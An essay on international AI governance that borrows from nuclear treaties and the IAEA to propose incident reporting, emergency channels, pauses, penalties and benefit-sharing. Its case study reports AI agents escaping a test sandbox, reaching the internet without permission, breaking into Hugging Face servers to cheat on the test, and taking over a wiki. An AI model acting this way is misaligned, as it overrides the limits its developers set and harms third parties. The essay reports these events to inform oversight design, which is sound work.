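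Iran's experience could also discourage governments from declaring their data centres, since an attacker could use the list given to inspectors to choose targets. India and Pakistan addressed this problem in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. An AI treaty could include the same promise for data centres.

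### Warnings of nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout first. Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and adopted it that September. It took effect in October.

The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. The government must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and where, and keep them informed as it learns more. Each member names a contact point available at all hours. The IAEA runs an emergency centre that passes on the information. A companion convention covers requests for help.

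Governments can agree on warnings more easily than on punishment because any of them might need one. A country that reports an accident today may be downwind of another country's accident next year. Sending a warning doesn't involve accusing anyone, so countries don't have to judge an ally or win a vote first. The country that reports the accident also loses little by doing so, particularly when its neighbours' instruments would soon detect the accident anyway.

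The convention is weak because it relies on the country responsible to report an accident and has no penalty for failing to do so. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied an accident there. Other governments at least knew that something had gone wrong, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave no comparable sign of where it came from.

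### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running on them got out of the test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face to cheat on the test. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 700 agents took part. They ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

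The earliest entries below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents communicated in an unapproved way and reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff on call let the test continue | OpenAI's security responders |
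| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, having told the police | The public, but nobody outside knew whose agents they were |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI took responsibility | Everyone |

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the day before, said that the model behind the attack was still unknown.

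No law clearly obliged OpenAI to report any of this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials might need a report to find out whether an incident meets these conditions, but the laws require a report only if it does.

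European law has a different gap, because the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said it had never released the model mainly responsible. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI for information, and it also asked Anthropic, because Anthropic's models had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and might open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

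An international body could have helped most on 16 July by sending Hugging Face's description of the attack to every frontier developer and asking each to check within a day whether the agents were its own. OpenAI might then have identified the agents as its own on 17 July instead of 20 July. The delay mattered because on 19 July agents in OpenAI's tests also got into some of the company's internal systems.

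Preventing the breach would have required acting on the alarm of 27 June. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses within seven days, its regulator would have known about the alarm by 4 July, a week before the intrusion began. But staff who knew the system had looked at the alarm and seen no need to stop, and an official reading a short report might well have agreed. Near-miss reports would be more useful if the regulator could compare them, because similar behaviour reported by several companies in the same month would be harder to dismiss than a single alarm.

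An outside body could also have investigated more freely. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, but their review stopped at 13 July. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. Their 91-page report therefore explains much less about OpenAI than about the agents.

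Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so a competent American regulator could have done nearly all of this. Another OpenAI incident from the spring makes a stronger case for an international regulator. Agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before they confirmed it in September. No treaty entitled German officials to a warning.

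### Reports, alarms and meetings for AI

An AI convention could copy most of the 1986 one, with deadlines in place of "forthwith". The times below are starting points for negotiation.

| Tool | Who triggers it | Who decides what follows | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The developer or the victim | The national regulator, which informs the international body | A short notice within 24 hours of discovery, a full account within 30 days |
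| Near-miss report | The developer | The national regulator | 7 days |
| Emergency channel | Any national contact point, or the body's duty officer | The duty officer passes on the warning, and each country protects itself | 1 hour |
| Meeting of states | The body's technical staff when a model crosses an agreed threshold, or any five members | The members | 3 days |
| Pause | The national regulator, or the body's director by request | The national regulator, with a meeting of states if it refuses | At once, for up to 14 days unless renewed |

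Arnold and Llerena recommend a simple notice first and a thorough report once the event is over, which lets engineers deal with the emergency before they write about it. Aviation has a similar deadline for the fuller account, since investigators normally send out a preliminary report within 30 days of a crash. Victims should be able to report too, because they may learn of an incident first. Hugging Face knew about its attack a week before OpenAI did. A report should not be treated as an admission of guilt. The European Commission already says this about its reporting form, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

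The emergency channel has to reach companies as well as governments. Stanciuc reported that Altman asked the Security Council for secure channels that would include infrastructure operators and technical experts. A duty officer should be able to forward a warning without asking a committee. Some warnings will be false, so each should include the sender's level of certainty and be withdrawn in a later message if it proves wrong.

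The channel could also offer victims practical help, as the nuclear convention on assistance does. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company had to run an open-weight model on its own machines. An international body could arrange in advance for victims to get access to suitable models.

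A meeting of states would suit a slower kind of danger, when a model has become capable of serious harm but has not yet caused any. The leaders who called for an international institution in September wanted states to meet at such moments. One had occurred the month before, when OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and paused some internal work on it until security improved (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had set the threshold, judged that Astra had reached it and chosen the response. At a meeting within three days, other governments could have asked for the evidence and started repairing their own systems.

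The treaty should make that meeting automatic. If members first had to vote on whether to hold it, the developer's home country would have a reason to delay. The technical staff would certify only that the model had passed the agreed tests, and members would decide how to respond.

### Who could order a pause

Hardly anyone objects to a regulator that receives reports. The power to stop an AI system is much more controversial, because a mistaken order could be expensive and a hostile government could use that power to hold back a rival's companies.

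The case for such a power rests partly on how companies have used their discretion. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. Altman told the Security Council that his company had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, but a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause at certain danger points, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The institute campaigns for strict controls, so the companies would probably describe the changes differently.

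A regulator should be able to stop a test or a group of agents on suspicion, but should need stronger evidence to withdraw a product. Halting one internal test for a few days does little harm to a developer, especially one that, like OpenAI, often runs several at once. Withdrawing a public model could interrupt the work of millions of people, including hospital staff and the engineers repairing the damage.

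National regulators should order these pauses, since they can reach the company within minutes and enforce the order through courts and police. The American government has already forced one developer to withdraw models. The international body's director could ask a national regulator for a pause, and if the regulator refused, members would meet within three days. Limiting each pause to 14 days would protect developers from officials who stop a system and then forget about it.

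People who fear a permanent loss of control will find a request too weak, because the national regulator may be slow or may be protecting its own country's project. But somebody in that country would still have to carry out an international order. An order would be much stronger than a request only if the international body could switch off chips remotely, which would give it a dangerous amount of power. Without remote shutdown, members can still block a model on their own territory, as Barbados's prime minister wants to be able to do. This protects their own users but does not stop the model running elsewhere.

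Diplomacy is too slow to manage an emergency as it happens. The Security Council took 40 days to answer the first report on North Korea, and 48 days to meet after the latest one on Iran. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two days. Nuclear diplomats measure danger by "breakout time", the time a country would need to build a bomb once it decided to, and the 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's at about a year. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI might be months, but could be hours or seconds for some important changes. Governments therefore have to agree in advance on who may act alone, then meet to review what that person did.

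### Penalties that can survive a veto

The United States and China hold most of the computing power, and each could veto any penalty against itself if an AI treaty sent violations to the UN Security Council. Permanent members can also veto penalties against their allies. Wasil recounts that Russia blocked stronger measures in the Council after the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found that Syria had broken the chemical weapons ban. But the OPCW's members could still suspend some of Syria's rights in 2021, because the organisation's rules gave no country a veto.

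An AI body could follow the OPCW and let a large majority of members, excluding the accused, decide on the penalties that the body controls. It could publish the finding, order more inspections, or suspend the violator's vote and its access to shared research. These measures are mild, but members could impose them within weeks. Governments could also fine their own companies, and countries that certify each other's regulation could restrict trade with a violator.

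Cutting off a country's chip supply is the strongest penalty short of force, but it works slowly. A country that already had 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month after deliveries stopped. The cut-off would hurt the country more in later years, as its rivals bought newer chips. It is therefore better at deterring a government that plans ahead than at stopping a violation in progress.

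The countries that supply chips could also adopt the snapback. They would agree in the treaty that deliveries stop 30 days after a country blocks an inspection, unless two-thirds of members vote to continue them. No single ally of the violator could then prevent the penalty. Deliveries would resume as soon as the violator let inspectors back in, which would give it a reason to do so.

Even this would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Factories in Taiwan make the most advanced ones using Dutch machines, but Taiwan depends on American military support and would be very unlikely to withhold chips from the United States. China is more exposed to a chip cut-off, but American export controls already deny it many advanced chips, which leaves less to threaten it with. China might be more interested in a promise of chips for as long as it complied.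 That would resemble the 2015 deal with Iran, which exchanged relief from sanctions for inspections and limits on Iran's nuclear program, and it would be just as vulnerable to a new American president who disliked it.

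## Deciding whether the same body should promote AI and share its benefits

Governments founded the IAEA on a bargain in which countries let inspectors check their nuclear activities and in return get help with peaceful ones, such as cancer treatment. An AI body could similarly offer countries chips in return for inspections, but an organisation with a duty to spread a technology may become reluctant to restrict it.

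### What the IAEA gives its members

*Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that all 82 countries at the 1956 conference on the IAEA's Statute supported the text. Bechhoefer and Stein thought the new agency unusual partly because it combined two functions. Article II of the Statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose.

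Under Article III, the agency may support research, supply materials and equipment, and train scientists, with special attention to poorer regions. At first, it could inspect only what it had helped to provide or what governments asked it to check, so a country that didn't want its help could also avoid inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty added to both sides of the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined had to accept safeguards whether or not they wanted help. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. The preamble, reproduced in NTI's *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, extends this principle to useful by-products of weapons research. The nuclear-armed countries also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

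The IAEA's verification and aid programmes now cost similar amounts. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of the 2026 operating budget of €436.1 million to verification. Aid costs about €160 million, made up of €129.1 million the agency expected for technical cooperation projects, largely from voluntary contributions, and €31.1 million from the operating budget to manage them.

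Only about 5% of the IAEA's project money goes to nuclear power. Human health receives 27% (€35.2 million), and roughly a quarter goes to safety work, including radiation protection and waste management. Most of the promotional work therefore has little to do with the technology that inspectors worry about, which makes it easier for the IAEA to combine promotion with inspection.

Members still argue over how to divide the budget. In February 2026 India's ambassador, speaking for the G-77 and China (2026), a large group of developing countries, called for a budget that treated promotion, safety and safeguards as equally important, and for "sufficient, assured and predictable" funds for technical cooperation. An AI body with both tasks should expect the same argument whenever it asks for more inspectors.

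### Why the United States split its Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and decide whether those stations were safe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a growing number of critics in the 1960s complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant locations were too weak. In the mid-1960s, the AEC had researchers update an old study of the worst accident a reactor could have. The results were alarming, and the AEC did not release them until 1973.

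By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters had a practical reason to agree, since people who distrusted the regulator were likely to oppose new plants. President Ford signed the law dividing the two jobs on 11 October 1974, and the NRC took over regulation the following January. According to the NRC, a research and development agency took over the rest of the AEC's work and later became part of the Department of Energy.

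Forty years later, the NRC (2014) credited the split with making oversight credible. But the NRC was assessing its own founding, and in 1979 the commission on Three Mile Island had still found traces of the promotional attitude. Japan's experience before Fukushima is better evidence that it is dangerous for the same body to promote and regulate nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety now requires members to separate their regulators from bodies that promote nuclear energy, although the IAEA, which hosts the convention's meetings, combines promotion with safeguards.

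The IAEA can combine promotion with oversight more safely than the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could because it doesn't license reactors. An inspector who counts plutonium in Japan has no stake in whether a cancer clinic the agency supports in Ghana succeeds. An AI body would have a more serious conflict of interest if it both distributed a model and judged its safety. Suppose clinics in forty countries were using a model the body had provided, and its testers then found that the model could evade monitoring. Withdrawing the model would shut down a service the body had created and draw complaints from forty governments, so its director might well be tempted to give the developer another month.

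A regulator without any promotional duty can make the opposite mistake and be too cautious. People blame it for accidents, but patients rarely learn that a delayed approval kept them from getting a treatment. That is a good reason to make regulators weigh the costs of their demands, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must when it orders changes to an existing plant. Regulators can do this without promoting the industry, whose companies can make the case for their own products.

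### Which countries need a reason to join

The main argument for a double mandate is that countries without leading AI companies would gain little from a body that only restricts AI. They would have to pay dues and pass laws, and the rules might preserve other countries' lead. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, demands, among other things, better access to computing power, energy and finance, and a real part in setting standards and safety tests.

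The IAEA's membership supports this argument. It has 180 members, 20 more than a decade ago, but only about thirty countries have nuclear power stations, so many of the others probably value its help with medicine and farming. But the OPCW has 193 members, even though it mainly enforces the ban on chemical weapons and its aid programme is small. Governments will join a restrictive body if they fear what it restricts and give up little by following its rules.

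Benefits also do least to attract the United States and China, the two countries whose membership matters most. Neither needs computing aid, and they would join mainly for assurance about each other. Membership matters less for a country with no large data centres, which could hardly break a limit on training runs even if it stayed outside. It matters more for countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield describes as large importers of advanced chips without effective regulation of frontier AI. A developer could move there to escape the rules. These countries can pay for chips, so permission to buy them would be a stronger incentive than aid.

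Poorer countries' membership matters because they would supply many of the votes needed to penalise a violator, and their markets give them some influence over companies. They also have a fair claim to assistance if they accept rules to control a danger that richer countries created.

Another benefit the body can offer countries is a share in its decisions, which requires few resources to provide. The IAEA Statute reserves some seats on the Board of Governors for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including at least one from each region, and the other 22 members are elected under regional quotas. An AI body could use a similar formula, which would give the United States and China seats without letting them decide everything.

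### Access to models, computing time and chips

Altman's forum would offer AI to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE). InternetUA's *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (2026) describes this as a form of certification in which countries would accept common rules, companies on their territory would undergo regular checks, and access to the most powerful models would depend on compliance.

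Access over the internet spreads relatively little dangerous capability, because users never receive the weights and the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. But a country that depends on this access also depends on the supplier's government. After the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, people in India called for faster work on the country's own AI. A treaty would have to protect compliant members from such decisions, perhaps by requiring notice and a vote before a supplier could cut them off. In July, Guterres asked for what Tanner and colleagues call "locked-in access" for developing countries. Altman's proposal would also have to specify who pays. OpenAI sells access, so without subsidies the promised benefit could be little more than permission to buy it.

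French President Emmanuel Macron would instead put the pressure on suppliers. He told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, allAfrica reported.

Participants in Bridgetown also wanted countries to have some computing power of their own. They proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for regional pools of chips that several countries would share, according to Xinhua. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Civil society groups propose a similar "global facility for public compute" that would link research centres through a central hub, Third World Network reports.

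Such pools would be affordable. The chips for five pools of 1,000 H100s each would cost about $150 million at $30,000 apiece, roughly what the IAEA spends on technical cooperation in a year, though power, buildings and staff would cost extra. The pools would also need rules, since 1,000 H100s can reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 29 days. If the operator limited each project to 100 chips for a month, a project could reach only about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is a hundredth of the EU's threshold but plenty for adapting a model to a local language or studying its faults. The operator would still have to monitor use, because someone could run an existing dangerous model on the chips.

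Some of this help would directly improve safety. The UN's scientific panel found that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A country that can test models in its own languages may find dangers that the developers missed.

Belfield makes promotion the third task of his agency and takes the wording of its mandate from the IAEA Statute. The agency would help countries acquire skills and computing infrastructure, and coordinate projects that use AI for public goods. The main incentive he offers, however, is permission to import advanced chips, which costs the agency nothing. He acknowledges that critics might object to an unfair division between countries that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not, as they have objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

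Chips also carry more risk than Altman's offer or the regional pools because the importing country controls them. India misused nuclear aid in this way when it made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in May 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI agreement should therefore require stricter checks on benefits that give the recipient more control. Online access might need only the supplier's monitoring, while a large shipment of chips should require inspections for as long as the chips are useful. The agreement should exclude the weights of the most dangerous models, since nobody can take back a copy.

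### Joint research and a joint laboratory

Joint safety research is the least contentious benefit to share. Belfield suggests that national AI safety institutes could specialise, with one studying how models work internally and another testing whether they help people make biological weapons. Every member could then use the results without paying for the whole programme. Britain and the United States had already agreed to exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test.

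Some findings would still need protection. A detailed test for biological danger could guide an attacker, and a better understanding of how models work may help developers make them more capable. The body could publish its general methods and keep the dangerous details within a small group. The body would need research staff in any case, because officials who only read companies' reports soon fall behind the technology. The IAEA, for example, has a laboratory near Vienna that analyses inspectors' samples.

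A joint laboratory that builds frontier models would be far more ambitious. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a UN organisation that would ban unauthorised work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many intellectual tasks. It would also coordinate an international programme to develop AGI and distribute the benefits. This could end the race between companies and give inspectors fewer sites to monitor.

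His thresholds, however, would cover far more than AGI. One is a training run of 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is less than 0.5% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The organisation would therefore have to authorise or absorb a great deal of ordinary AI development.

A joint laboratory would also have a worse version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, because it would build the most dangerous models, judge their safety and have promised their benefits to its members. If its model failed a test, no rival laboratory could lawfully offer a safer one. Christoph wants a scientific board and an ethics commission inside the organisation, but both would belong to the institution they were meant to restrain. The laboratory would need a regulator with separate staff and the power to stop its work.

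Belfield separates the two, proposing a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to train frontier models in secure facilities, alongside the agency that sets standards and monitors compliance. Governments could start this partnership more easily than a worldwide laboratory because China would not have to agree, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. But China might respond by speeding up its own programme, which would intensify the race that a joint laboratory is supposed to end.

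### One body or two

Governments could assign regulation and benefit-sharing to one body, to separate departments within one body, or to two bodies. The table compares how these arrangements would probably work.

| Arrangement | Membership | Independence | Spread of dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body with both tasks | Broadest, since countries join for the benefits | Weakest, since the same officials promote AI and restrict it | Checks can accompany every benefit, but officials may overlook risks to keep a project going |
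| One body with separate departments | Nearly as broad | Better, though both departments answer to the same director and members | Inspectors can review a project before it starts, if the director lets them object |
| Two bodies | Narrower for the regulator, unless benefits depend on joining it | Strongest | Depends on whether the two share information and conditions |

The IAEA has separate departments for technical cooperation and safeguards, but they share a director general and a Board, so the governments that decide whether a country has broken the rules also approve aid projects. An AI body could separate the two functions more fully by giving inspections a guaranteed share of the budget and letting the chief inspector report directly to members. These protections would probably be enough if the benefits were training, testing equipment and small amounts of computing time.

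If the benefits include frontier models or large numbers of chips, two bodies would be better. The regulator could still do safety research and help countries set up their own regulators, since both are part of its job. A separate fund would pay for computing power and access to models, but could not overrule the regulator's safety decisions.

The fund should support only countries that have joined the regulator and admit its inspectors. Otherwise, governments could take the benefits and ignore the rules. But it should not cut aid automatically after every adverse finding. If it did, inspectors would know that a critical report might close a hospital's AI service, which would bring back the conflict that the separation was meant to remove. Cutting aid might also end the inspections, as it may have done in North Korea. The fund could suspend shipments of chips at once, because more chips might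 make a violation worse, and leave decisions about other help to its members.

Such conditions will be weaker if countries can get similar benefits elsewhere. They can already download capable open-weight models for free, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization might offer help without inspections. The fund would therefore have to offer something hard to get elsewhere, such as subsidised computing time that members could rely on for several years.
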